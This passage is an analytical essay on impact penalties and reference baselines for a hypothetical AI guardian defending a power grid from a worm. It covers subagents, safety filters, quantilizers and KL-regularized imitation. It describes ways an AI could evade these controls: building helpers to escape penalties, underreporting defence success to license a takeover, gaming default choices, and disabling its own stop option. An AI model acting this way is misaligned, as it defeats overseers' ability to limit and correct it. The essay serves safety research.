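In the comments on Vika's post, adamShimi proposed comparing each possible next state with the present one. Hitting a pedestrian would change the present state more than braking would, so the agent should brake. The proposal also suits a guardian, since a blackout would be a large change from a present with the lights on. Alex Turner replied that this comparison would give an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because being switched off would count as a large change from its present running state.

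### When doing nothing means dropping the defence

All versions of the stepwise baseline need a null action, and Krakovna and colleagues assume one with the same effect as switching the agent off for a step. For the car on the motorway, this probably means a crash. Lindner and colleagues consider this problem especially serious for the stepwise baseline because that baseline starts each comparison from the previous state, in which the car is already moving. The inaction baseline usually starts from a parked car, but it has the same problem if the AI takes over from a human driver at full speed. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task that requires a series of actions and becomes harmful if interrupted.

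If a guardian is already holding off an attack and has to block the attacker again every few minutes, doing nothing means dropping the defence, so the default outcome at every step is a blackout.

This has two effects, which a car on a winding road illustrates. First, the driver incurs a penalty each time it turns the wheel, because each turn prevents a crash. Vika describes this effect in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, and calls it a general flaw in inaction rollouts. A guardian would likewise incur the 40 points for the households again at each step of the defence, although it is preventing only one blackout.

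The other effect is that an AI incurs no penalty for damage that would also have happened under the default. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the driver incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because a crash would have spilled it too. Similarly, if the blackout would have destroyed a hospital's records, a guardian would incur no penalty for destroying them during its defence.

More recent work still relies on a safe default. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let a group of weaker overseers, such as smaller AI models, score each action that a stronger AI proposes. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for a baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. Instead of fixing the penalty weight, they adjust it after every step:

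new weight = old weight + *η* × (loss − *α*)

The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly the last step went, *α* is the average loss the designers will accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises after a bad step and falls after a good one. Overman and Bayati prove that this keeps the average loss near or below *α* in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the situations the AI meets. The proof requires that the AI stops causing losses when it is cautious enough, and at a high enough weight, their AI always chooses the baseline action.

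If that action means dropping a defence, the requirement fails. Suppose the loss includes blackouts. A few failures raise the weight until the guardian stops defending. The blackout then causes more losses, each of which raises the weight again. Overman and Bayati don't discuss this case, but it follows from the formula. They do allow the baseline to be whichever action does least harm by some known measure, which would prevent this if the designers had such a measure for attacks in progress.

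Another option is to choose a more useful null action. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" for the driver, but say such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Turner suggests training a simple policy to represent what should normally happen and using it in place of doing nothing. Marklund and colleagues describe a related idea from Vanessa Kosoy, in which the AI is compared with an agent that hands every decision to a human.

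*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes fixing the defaults in a contract for insuring AI agents. An agent would pay a charge before each risky action, based on the risk of the action minus the risk of a safe default. A fixed rule describes what the agent does afterwards in both cases. The default is the action that keeps the same intention but commits the agent to the least in the outside world. For example, the agent saves a draft instead of sending an email, or prepares a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice. The operator can't choose the default after seeing the charge, because it could then pick whichever default made the action look safest.

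Under such a contract, a guardian's default might be to prepare a defence and wait for a person to approve it. This is sensible if there is time to wait, but otherwise the blackout again happens under the default. Chen's penalty is never below zero, so an action that reduces risk, such as a rescue, would receive no penalty. A takeover would also go unpenalised if the contract's measure of loss gave enough weight to the blackout and too little to the loss of control.

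During an attack, the most suitable null action is probably to keep the current defence running unchanged. The guardian would then be penalised for escalating, but not repeatedly penalised for continuing the same defence. However, this treats whatever defence is already running as normal. If the guardian has already taken over 300 million computers, keeping control of them would count as doing nothing.

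### Building a helper

Armstrong objects that an agent can avoid the stepwise baseline's penalty by building a second agent, a *subagent*, and then choosing the null action forever. The actual and baseline states are then always the same, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. This objection applies even when the task is safe to interrupt. Armstrong shows in his post that the strategy defeats every deviation measure that doesn't use forecasts, including the long list of variables that he and Levinstein proposed.

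The only remaining protection is the penalty for building the subagent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a grid on which a robot earns its reward at a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the robot could reach a red button, which stands for some power the designers don't want it to have. The robot assembles a subagent without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act freely, and finally attaches the legs. The robot itself never gets closer to the red button or further from it, so it builds the subagent without any penalty.

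Vika replied that the example leaves out the forecasts that are supposed to catch delayed effects. With an inaction rollout, the designers compare a future in which the agent builds the subagent and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing at all. If the subagent changes anything the measure tracks, the two forecasts differ and the agent incurs the penalty when it builds the subagent. Designers could make this more likely by including a goal that every state satisfies except the one before the subagent existed.

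Armstrong answered that it isn't enough to penalize building the subagent, because the penalty would have to be larger than the penalty for the agent's other useful actions. A subagent can control its effects very finely, so building one might incur a smaller penalty than almost anything else that gets the task done. The penalty would still be larger than for doing nothing forever, but designers want the agent to do something, and will set the penalty's weight low enough to allow it.

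Armstrong concedes to Vika that a forecast of pure inaction constrains the subagent. The agent really does nothing after building the subagent, so the subagent can't tell the forecast from reality, and therefore can't behave well only in the forecast. The subagent could do both if the forecast used any other policy. Vika, in turn, accepts that building a subagent amounts to switching from the stepwise baseline to an inaction baseline that starts at that moment. The switch can benefit the agent, which no longer incurs a penalty for every turn of the wheel.

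After the switch, the limits on the subagent depend largely on the deviation measure. If the measure counts changes in the world, the subagent's changes count too. If it counts only what the original agent is able to do, the subagent can become powerful as long as the original agent doesn't. In Armstrong's example, the subagent may not press the red button, but it may acquire the power that the button was meant to guard.

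A rule against building subagents would need to define "subagent", and Armstrong doubts that anyone can. He compares a subagent programmed to go straight ahead with a boulder rolling in the same direction, since neither will turn aside. A guardian's work includes many borderline cases, such as a server that installs patches automatically. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a person to act for it instead of building a subagent.

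Chen's insurance scheme has a similar gap. Within one contract, an agent can't lower its total charge by splitting a large action into small ones, because the charge depends only on the total exposure. But Chen says this result doesn't automatically hold for an agent that acts through a proxy. The contract has to deal with proxies separately, for instance by counting everything under common control as one party.

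### Giving up options to lower the penalty

Armstrong also argues that these penalties make an agent *time-inconsistent*, meaning it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. On his grid, the short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. Taking it makes the red button easier to reach, which raises the penalty, so the robot takes a long detour. But if the robot can first disable its own ability to turn, the red button stays out of reach and the short route adds no extra penalty. Pressing the red button was never the robot's goal, so it gives up the option only because the penalty counts options.

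This is a problem with the deviation measure more than with the baseline. It arises whenever the measure depends on what the agent could do in the future, and Armstrong also finds it under the inaction baseline. In the worm case, the measure counts households and computers, so a guardian would gain nothing by restricting itself.

Where the problem arises, it isn't always harmful. A guardian would be safer if it permanently gave up the ability to read the files on the computers it protects. It would be less safe if the restriction expired after the designers had calculated the penalty, or if a helper kept the ability. A guardian might also disable its ability to call off a defence, which could leave people unable to stop it with an order.

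### Machinery that runs by itself

Armstrong and Vika don't discuss guardians, but their exchange implies that the stepwise baseline favours automatic defences, including very intrusive ones. A defence that needs the guardian's attention incurs a penalty at every step, while one that runs by itself incurs a penalty only at the start, because its machinery is then part of the default.

Suppose the worm keeps attacking and the guardian has to renew a narrow defence every hour. The penalty is 41 points for the first hour and 40 for each later hour, because the power would fail if the guardian stopped. Over nine hours, the total is 361 points. A takeover that runs by itself has a one-time penalty of 340 points, 40 for the households and 300 for the computers. If the guardian expects the attack to last nine hours or more, the takeover has the lower penalty, even if both defences are equally likely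 to succeed. A narrow defence that ran by itself would have a penalty of only 41 points, and the guardian would choose that if it could build one, so the danger is greatest when only the intrusive defence can run unattended.

The stepwise baseline also discourages the guardian from giving up its control of the computers. Once the worm is gone, doing nothing would leave 300 million computers under the guardian's control, so returning them would incur a penalty of 300 points. Under the inaction baseline, returning them would lower the penalty by 300 points.

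People could still dismantle the machinery themselves. If they start and the guardian would have to act to stop them, the default is that they succeed, so the guardian incurs a penalty for resisting. This protection disappears if the machinery resists removal automatically, because by the time people try to remove it, their failure is part of the default. The guardian might incur a penalty for that feature when it builds the machinery, if the forecast extends to the day when people try to remove it.

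## Arguments about the least intervention that suffices

The inaction baselines compare a guardian's defence with doing nothing. The minimal-response baseline compares it with doing just enough, much as the legal requirement of necessity limits a defender to the force the situation demands. Designers find this baseline in two steps. They list every action that keeps the chance of a catastrophe at or below a tolerance, *δ*, and then pick the action on the list with the smallest deviation. If *D*(*a*) is the deviation of an action *a*, and *m* is the action they pick, then

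penalty = *μ* × max(0, *D*(*a*) − *D*(*m*))

The guardian incurs a penalty only for going beyond *m*.

In the worm case, suppose people accept a 15% chance of a blackout and measure deviation by the number of computers altered. All three defences are on the list, and the narrow one alters the fewest computers, so it is *m*. With a penalty weight of 1, the penalty is 0 for the narrow defence, 29 for the wide one and 299 for the takeover. Standing by isn't on the list, but it also gets no penalty because it alters no computers, so only the reward for the task can favour the narrow defence over standing by. If the guardian earns 10 points for keeping the power on, its expected score is 9 for the narrow defence, 0 for standing by, −19.3 for the wide defence and about −289 for the takeover.

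With these settings, the baseline passes both tests. Under Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, the same 10-point reward never made the narrow defence the best choice. But the settings include a tolerance, a way of measuring deviation and a known success rate for each defence, and the designers need a source for each of these.

### The minimality principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *minimality principle* applies a similar idea to the first very advanced AI. He argues that building such a system is so dangerous that any extra power adds to the danger. The AI should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next AIs from destroying the world a few months later.

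Yudkowsky judges a plan by how dangerous the thinking behind it is, not by how risky its physical steps look. He considers it dangerous for an AI to search for strategies across every possible field. He thinks an AI should do most of its searching within one field, and that its programmers should be able to see any wider search, permit it and have the results checked.

This could reverse the ranking of a guardian's defences. Installing a standard patch on 30 million computers might take only routine reasoning, while a defence that alters 1 million might depend on predicting and manipulating the attacker. A penalty on the number of computers altered favours the second plan, but the minimality principle probably favours the first. However, the principle is a maxim, not a formula, and a deviation measure that covers only the outside world can't be used to apply it.

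### Safety filters

Control engineers have turned "as little as possible" into a calculation. A *safety filter* monitors a machine while it runs and changes any command that could lead to a catastrophic failure. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, survey filters for robots, drones and cars, and automatic collision avoidance in aircraft works on the same principle. At each moment, one common type of filter solves this problem:

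minimize ½‖*u* − *u*₀‖², subject to *u* keeping the system in the safe set

Here *u*₀ is the command the driver or control program gave, and *u* is the command the filter sends to the machine. The double bars mean the distance between the two. Squaring it makes one large correction count for more than several small ones, and the ½ only simplifies the algebra. The *safe set* contains the states from which the machine can stay safe indefinitely. A drone flying towards a wall too fast to stop is outside the safe set even before it hits the wall.

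Suppose a driver tells a car to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, but the car will stay in the safe set only if it brakes at 1 or more. The filter brakes at exactly 1, a change of 3 from the driver's command. Braking at 4 would also be safe, but would change the command by 6. If the driver's command is already safe, the smallest possible change is zero, and the filter leaves the command alone.

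To keep the machine in the safe set, engineers often use a *control barrier function*, *h*, which is zero at the edge of the set and positive inside it. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, use the condition

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − *c*) × *h*(present state)

where *c* is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If *c* is 0.2 and the present margin is 10, the next step must leave a margin of at least 8. The machine may approach the edge, but it has to do so more and more slowly.

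A filter of this kind requires every command to be safe and minimizes only the size of the change. It therefore needs no penalty weight that makes a rescue worthwhile, because a rescue is never ruled out for requiring too large a change. Hsu and colleagues add that engineers can design a filter without knowing what task the machine will perform. This would suit a guardian with a limited mandate, since its designers would have to specify which dangers it should prevent but not how people should otherwise live.

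*Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending filters to generative AI. In one example, an AI giving advice changes what it is about to say so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

### Rare interventions or small ones

The filter that Hsu and colleagues call "least-restrictive" leaves every command unchanged until the machine is about to exit the largest possible safe set, and then takes over completely, so it doesn't minimize the size of a correction. The other type of filter, which sends the safe command closest to the original, often steps in earlier but changes the command less.

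*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compared the closest-command filter with the last-resort filter in a racing simulator with 83 people, 25 of whom drove without a filter. The closest-command filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, against 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average change to the drivers' steering, throttle and brake inputs was smaller, at 0.184 against 0.305. Drivers felt more in control with the closest-command filter, and the two filters did not differ significantly in how many failures they allowed.

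A guardian's designers would face a similar choice between frequent small restrictions and rare complete ones. The drivers' preference is weak evidence about which is better for society, because arrows on the screen showed them every correction and each assisted session lasted only ten minutes.

Making the smallest correction at each moment may also add up to more intervention than necessary. Autenrieb and colleagues trained a filter to estimate how much correction it would need later, and tested it on a simulated drone flying around obstacles. Over 100 starting positions, the filter cut total intervention, measured as the sum of squared corrections, by about half compared with an ordinary filter. The safety condition stayed fixed, so under the assumptions of their proof, the drone remains safe even if a bad estimate leads to unnecessary corrections.

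The far-sighted filter saves effort partly by correcting commands that are still safe. This is sensible for a drone, but a guardian that reasoned the same way could restrict people who have done nothing dangerous yet, on the grounds that stopping them later would take more force. The total intervention also depends on how far ahead the guardian plans. As under the stepwise baseline, a narrow defence that needs constant renewal can add up to more intervention than a takeover if the attack lasts long enough.

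### Chen's safe default

The safe default in Chen's insurance contract is also a least action, which Chen calls "minimal-authority" because it commits the agent to as little as possible. The charge for an action *a*, or toll, is

toll = *ρ*(*L*ₐ) − *ρ*(*L*₀)

*L*ₐ is the loss by the end of the contract if the agent takes the action, and *L*₀ is the loss if it takes the default. Both losses are uncertain, so *ρ* turns each into a single number and can give extra weight to large losses.

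Chen's standard choice for *ρ* is

*ρ*(*L*) = (1/*θ*) × ln(average of exp(*θL*))

where a larger *θ* means more caution. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing $1,000, and the default can't lose anything. The average loss is $10, but with *θ* = 0.005 the toll is about $181.

The contract fixes the default in advance because a riskier default would lower the toll. If the default carried a risk priced at $150, the toll would fall from $181 to $31, although the action would be just as dangerous. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) lists five ways operators can cheat, including choosing the default after seeing the toll. A guardian could cheat in the same way if it could decide during the attack which response was the least intervention that would suffice. It could name the takeover and then carry it out without a penalty.

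Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, shows what fixing the defaults could look like in practice. The scheme sorts an agent's actions into seven classes. Reading data, adding records and making small payments need no substitute, so the agent simply goes ahead. The other four classes have these defaults:

| Intended action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Change existing data in a reversible way | Work out the change and record it without applying it |
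| Destroy data | Log the proposal |
| Make a large payment | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Commit an outside party | Pause and refer the request to a person |

The contract publicly states the limit for a small payment, and that limit doesn't rise with the agent's risk budget. Otherwise, an agent with a large budget could treat large refunds as small. A guardian needs a similar rule so that a large intervention doesn't count as small just because the threat is large.

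But Chen only requires the default to be minimal, so it may not suffice. For example, logging a proposed defence does not stop a worm. Chen also accepts that an agent may refuse to act if it has no less risky substitute, and does not claim that tolls improve outcomes in general. To use the idea for a guardian, people would have to choose each default from responses they had already tested against the relevant kind of threat.

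### Choosing what to measure from

The minimal-response baseline needs another reference point, because "least" means closest to something. If every defence on the list achieves the same rescue, it hardly matters whether the designers measure from the world before the attack, (0, 0), or the world without the guardian, (40, 0), which are the two most obvious choices. Either way, a successful wide defence deviates by 29 points more than a successful narrow one.

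The choice matters when a partial rescue is possible. Suppose the designers define a catastrophe as more than 20 million households losing power. By altering 1 million computers, the guardian could either stop the worm or steer it so that it cuts power to only 19 million households. Measured from (40, 0), the full rescue deviates by 41 points and the partial rescue by 22. The guardian would choose the partial rescue, because leaving 19 million households without power is closer to what would have happened if it had done nothing.

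Measuring from (40, 0) also brings back the incentive to fail, though only up to the tolerance. The narrow defence's expected deviation is 37 points if it fails 10% of the time and 35 if it fails 15%. Measuring from (0, 0) removes both problems but brings back the incentive to interfere with unrelated changes.

A guardian's impact could be measured by its intervention instead of the result, as in safety filters. A filter's reference point is the driver's command, and a guardian's nearest equivalent may be the way owners have set up their computers. The measure would then include the machines the guardian alters but not the households it saves, as in the calculation with the 15% tolerance. The guardian would gain nothing from a partial rescue or a deliberate failure.

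The designers would still have to decide how much each kind of alteration counts. Ten minutes without a hospital's network may matter more than a patch on a million laptops. Filters need such weights too, and *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) includes them explicitly in the quantity to minimize. It also notes that different original controllers and barrier functions can lead to different behaviour. Some combinations can make a machine settle in a state nobody wanted. So the designers should publish the reference point and the weights before an attack, and test them together with the rest of the system.

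### Knowing which actions suffice

For a machine with known physics, engineers can in principle calculate exactly which commands are safe. But according to Hsu and colleagues, the standard exact method becomes impractical beyond about six continuous variables, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Most filters therefore use a smaller safe set that is easier to calculate, so they sometimes correct harmless commands. A model of the world's computer networks and the people attacking them would need far more than six variables.

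Neural networks can learn approximate safe sets for complicated systems, but Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, stress that these sets carry no guarantee until somebody verifies them. One method is to start the system from many random states that look safe and count the failures. This takes many trials when the tolerated failure rate is low. Even if a defence never fails, it takes 19 independent trials to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 15%, 59 trials for 5% and 299 for 1%. The trials would also have to resemble the real attack, and an intelligent attacker will try to make the attack different from them.

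According to *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, a filter also needs up-to-date information with justified limits on its error, corrective actions the machine can perform, and a fallback in case the calculation fails. The calculation can fail because no safe command exists. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study how this happens when the safety condition requires more than the machine's motors or other controls can deliver.

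A guardian's list of sufficient interventions can also be empty. If people accept only a 0.05% chance of a blackout, even the takeover isn't good enough, since it fails 0.1% of the time. The designers need a rule for this case. If the rule were to use whatever has the lowest risk, the guardian would choose the takeover, so setting a standard that no intervention can meet would permit the most forceful one.

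Uncertainty may also affect a guardian differently from a robot. Hsu and colleagues describe the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot that assumes the worst about everybody nearby becomes too cautious to do its job. A guardian that assumes the worst about an attacker will instead conclude that small defences won't work, and will use more force.

The guardian could also benefit from underrating small defences. Suppose it reports that the narrow defence works 80% of the time when the true figure is 90%. At a 15% tolerance, the narrow defence no longer qualifies, the wide defence becomes the baseline, and the guardian can alter 30 million computers without a penalty. The estimates should therefore come from people or systems that gain nothing from a larger intervention, and for familiar threats they should be ready before the attack.

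### Setting the tolerance

Even with perfect knowledge, the tolerance largely decides the result.

| Accepted chance of a blackout | Defences that suffice | Minimal response | Computers it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Narrow, wide, takeover | Narrow | 1 million |
| 5% | Wide, takeover | Wide | 30 million |
| 1% | Takeover | Takeover | 300 million |
| 0.05% | None | None | – |

The changes are sudden. Lowering the tolerance from 3% to 2.9% makes the wide defence insufficient and raises the number of computers the guardian may alter without a penalty from 30 million to 300 million. The minimal-response baseline therefore restrains a guardian only to the extent that people are willing to accept some risk.

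People will probably accept less risk when the catastrophe is worse, so the baseline is weakest against the worst threats. Hsu and colleagues accept a small chance of failure in a robot vacuum cleaner but warn against relying on low probabilities in high-stakes fields such as driving, where rare events may matter most. Setting the tolerance to zero means requiring safety in every case the designers consider possible. That would rule out every limited defence with even a slight chance of failure, though it may sound reasonable when human survival is at stake.

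A tolerance also needs a period, because the same figure can permit the gentlest defence over one period and only the most extreme over another. Hsu and colleagues note that engineers sometimes limit the chance of failure at each step and sometimes over a longer time. Suppose ten independent worms attack each year. The narrow defence meets a 15% tolerance for each attack, but using it against all ten gives a 65% chance of at least one blackout that year. If the 15% applies to the whole year, a defence may fail against only about 1.6% of attacks, and only the takeover is good enough.

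Mathematics can't determine the right tolerance. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025), for example, treats tolerances as inputs to the filter. Oh and colleagues suggest how people might agree on such inputs, describing a machine's stated operating conditions as a kind of "social contract" between its operator, the public and policymakers. A guardian's contract could state the tolerance for each kind of threat and the period it covers. If people set these figures before a threat appears, panic and the guardian's own forecasts can't lower them during an attack.

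An exchange rate between risk and intrusion would avoid the sudden jumps. The wide defence alters 29 million more computers than the narrow one and saves an average of 2.8 million more households from a blackout, or about 10 computers per additional household. The takeover alters about 233 more computers than the wide defence for each additional household it saves. A limit of 50 computers per additional household would permit the wide defence and rule out the takeover. But choosing that limit means deciding how many altered computers a household's electricity is worth, which is much the same judgement as choosing a penalty weight.

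A simpler safeguard is a ceiling on what the guardian may do, whatever the tolerance. The ceiling could forbid lasting control of other people's computers. If no defence below the ceiling met the tolerance, the guardian would use the most reliable of them and tell people how much risk remained. In the worm case, it would use the wide defence, leaving a 3% chance of a blackout. People would have to accept in advance whatever risk remained, even for catastrophes much worse than a blackout.

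## Arguments about what a competent human institution would do

Under the minimal-response baseline, designers must set a tolerance for risk and decide how much each kind of intrusion counts. A good emergency agency routinely makes judgements like these, so designers could use its conduct as the standard and penalize the guardian only for departing from it.

To do this, they replace the null action with a *reference policy*. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the AI is penalized for departing from its reference policy. "Always do nothing" is one possible reference policy.

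### From doing nothing to doing what is normal

Alex Turner's "dumber" default policy, which represents what should normally happen, is one example. The penalty would let the AI make limited improvements on it. In the same comments on Vika's post, adamShimi had asked whether designers should judge the default before using it, since sometimes the default is fine and sometimes a pedestrian dies. Vika answered that specifying what should happen usually requires people to supply information about each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. Turner asked, "how do you know what should happen?" Designers of a guardian have to answer this question because a guardian's purpose is to prevent harm that would happen by default.

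Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested instead measuring impact against what people expected the agent to do. Shah's example was traffic. If "doing nothing" means that all the other drivers fall unconscious at the wheel, the default is a road full of wrecks, and each driver who stays awake has an enormous impact on everyone else. If the reference is what people expect, normal driving has almost no impact and falling unconscious has a great deal, which matches how people talk about impact.

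Vika replied that the ordinary inaction baseline also handles the example, because it compares each driver with one who never left the garage. Shah objected that the roads in that baseline would always be empty, so everyone would feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles per hour. Vika's stronger point was that a person's expectations are subjective, hard to extract, and possibly inconsistent, since someone can be surprised by an event and also think it was predictable. Shah agreed that the idea would be hard to turn into code, and had offered it as an account of what people call impactful, not as a way to prevent catastrophes.

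Measuring a guardian's impact against what people expect has a clear advantage. People expect a guardian to attempt rescues, as they expect a fire brigade to put out fires, so a rescue wouldn't count as impact but a failure to attempt one would. However, people's expectations adapt to the guardian's behavior. If it took over millions of computers in each of its first three emergencies, people would expect it to do so in the fourth, and the takeover would no longer count as impact. What a *competent* institution would do is a steadier standard, because it doesn't change when the guardian misbehaves.

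It is also close to Lindner and colleagues' suggestion that experts design a policy known to be safe. They say that how to design safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control is an open problem, and that researchers must solve it before using impact penalties in such tasks. Copying people who already do the job well might be easier than designing a policy from scratch.

### Choosing from the better part of human conduct

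An exact copy of an agency would be no better than the agency. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to do better without departing too far from human conduct. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if this causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a *quantilizer*, ranks the actions people might take by how well they serve the goal and keeps the top fraction *q*. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often people would take each one, rather than picking the best action it can find.

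The advantage is a limit on harm that designers can calculate without knowing what the harm is. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the agency takes action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer drops the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest by at most 1/*q*, so *Q*(*a*) is never more than *p*(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the cost of an action, and no cost is negative, then

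Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

where Σ means the sum over all actions. The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost and the right side is the agency's, multiplied by 1/*q*. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer can do at most ten times as much harm on average as the agency would.

In the worm case, the institution could be a hypothetical agency with the guardian's four options. Faced with many such worms, it would stand by 20% of the time, mount the narrow defence 60% of the time, mount the wide defence 19.9% of the time, and take lasting control 0.1% of the time. The quantilizer ranks the options by their chance of stopping the worm, which puts lasting control at the top. The cost is the number of computers altered.

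| *q* | Stand by | Narrow | Wide | Takeover | Average computers altered | Limit on that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copy) | 20% | 60% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 6.9 million | 6.9 million |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 39.8% | 0.2% | 13.1 million | 13.7 million |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% | 32.7 million | 68.7 million |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 300 million | 6,870 million |

Choosing from the top half raises the chance of stopping the worm from about 73% to 93% and nearly doubles the number of computers altered. At *q* = 0.001, the quantilizer always takes over, and the limit still holds but is too high to protect anyone.

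According to *when to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that a quantilizer scores at least as high on the goal as any other policy that makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is for people. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution of actions would come from and how designers should set the acceptable risk. It adds that a quantilizer probably wouldn't build other systems as quantilizers, which brings back the problem of a guardian's helpers.

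The limit is also weaker over a series of decisions. If a guardian chooses from the top half at each of ten steps, it can be up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the agency to carry out a given ten-step plan. Choosing once among complete plans keeps the factor at 2, but then the designers need to know how likely the agency is to carry out each plan, which is much harder to learn than what the agency usually does next.

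A more basic difficulty is that quantilizing offers little protection when the institution almost always fails, although it improves on one that often succeeds. Suppose the agency would stop a certain worm only once in 10,000 attempts. To succeed almost every time, a guardian would need a *q* of about 1 in 10,000, and the limit would then allow 10,000 times the agency's expected harm.

### Penalizing distance from the reference

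Designers can also let the AI choose any policy and subtract a penalty for its statistical distance from the reference policy. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If *π* is the AI's policy and *β* is the reference policy, the AI's score for a single decision is

score = expected reward − *μ* × KL(*π*‖*β*)

KL(*π*‖*β*) = Σ *π*(*a*) × ln(*π*(*a*)/*β*(*a*))

where *μ* is the penalty weight. With the agency above as the reference, a guardian that always mounts the narrow defence has a divergence of ln(1/0.6), or about 0.5. One that always stands by has a divergence of 1.6, and one that always takes over has a divergence of 6.9. On these numbers, the penalty passes both tests for a baseline. It favours a proportionate defence over standing by, and it weighs most heavily on the takeover.

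This measure passes because it compares the guardian's conduct with the agency's, not one state of the world with another, so the 40 million households that keep their electricity aren't counted. A guardian doesn't lower its penalty by cutting the power after the rescue, since the agency wouldn't do that. However, the penalty depends on how unusual an action is, not how harmful it is, so a harmless new technique can incur a larger penalty than a familiar abuse.

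In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues note that developers already trained leading language models this way, using a text-predicting model as the reference. They also explain why developers prefer KL divergence to simpler measures. KL divergence is infinite for any policy that sometimes takes an action the reference policy never takes. *Total variation distance*, which is based on plain differences between probabilities, can be as small as 0.05 if the agency would never take over and the guardian does so 5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the AI's reward. If maximizing the reward is dangerous, the limit therefore makes only dangerous actions more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

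### Why a learned imitation can fail in a new emergency

The designers would have only a model trained on records of what the agency did, and a guardian can be close to the model without being close to the agency. Suppose the agency would never take over, but the model gives a takeover a probability of 0.5% because the records can't rule it out. The agency's divergence from the model is only 0.005, so the model looks excellent. But a guardian that copies the model exactly, and so has zero divergence from it, has an infinite divergence from the agency.

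Cohen and colleagues show that this gap matters most in situations that have never occurred. They consider an ideal learner that keeps a large collection of possible explanations of people's behaviour, each written as a computer program. It gives more weight to programs that fit the record and to shorter programs, halving the initial weight for every extra bit of length.

For any program that describes the agency well, there is a second program that behaves identically until some event *E* first happens and then does whatever earns the most reward. The two make the same predictions until *E* happens, so no evidence from before then can distinguish them. The second program needs only extra instructions for recognizing *E* and maximizing reward. If those instructions take Δ bits, its weight stays at least 2^(−Δ) times the first program's.

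When *E* happens, the imitation therefore still gives some probability to maximizing reward. An AI that maximizes reward from then on has a total divergence of at most Δ × ln 2, however long it continues. If Δ were 20, the second program would keep about a millionth of the first one's weight, and the total divergence would be at most about 14. A designer who allows a total divergence of 14 lets the AI maximize reward from then on, even if the people it imitates never would.

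More data hardly helps. As the record grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complicated, and Δ grows with it, but Cohen and colleagues prove that Δ grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They point to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but keep encountering new road conditions.

This problem is especially serious for a guardian, because new emergencies are a large part of its work. An agency's records mostly cover fires, floods and familiar computer worms, which the agency can often handle alone. New kinds of attack are covered least, and the penalty would restrain the guardian least during one. The theorem doesn't show that every guardian would exploit this weaker restraint. It assumes an ideal learner that no computer can run, and the weaker restraint is dangerous only if the reward is badly specified and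 the guardian is capable enough to find a policy that exploits that reward.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model. An AI played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty for each token, a short piece of text. Once the AI found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the AI from learning anything. Armstrong and Levinstein had predicted this problem with penalty weights. The researchers then set a fixed limit on the total divergence from the reference policy in each conversation, either 10 or 20.

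When allowed a total divergence of 20, the AI learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5 out of 1. The AI used much of the allowed divergence on the first few silences, after which the imitation predicted more silence. With a total of 10, the AI did the same less consistently. A divergence of 10 corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even that share of real teachers would keep silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model compared conversations and rated the AI with a total of 20 above the original Mixtral in only 11% of cases.

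In longer conversations, silences were at least as frequent, although the same allowance had to cover more text. A limit that looks strict at each step can therefore permit a permanent change in behaviour, which is a concern for a guardian that works for years. The experiment did not confirm that reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple, and a silent teacher is far less harmful than a seized power grid. When Cohen and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in 2025, they still described existing systems as too weak to show exactly the failure they predicted.

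### An imitation that asks for help

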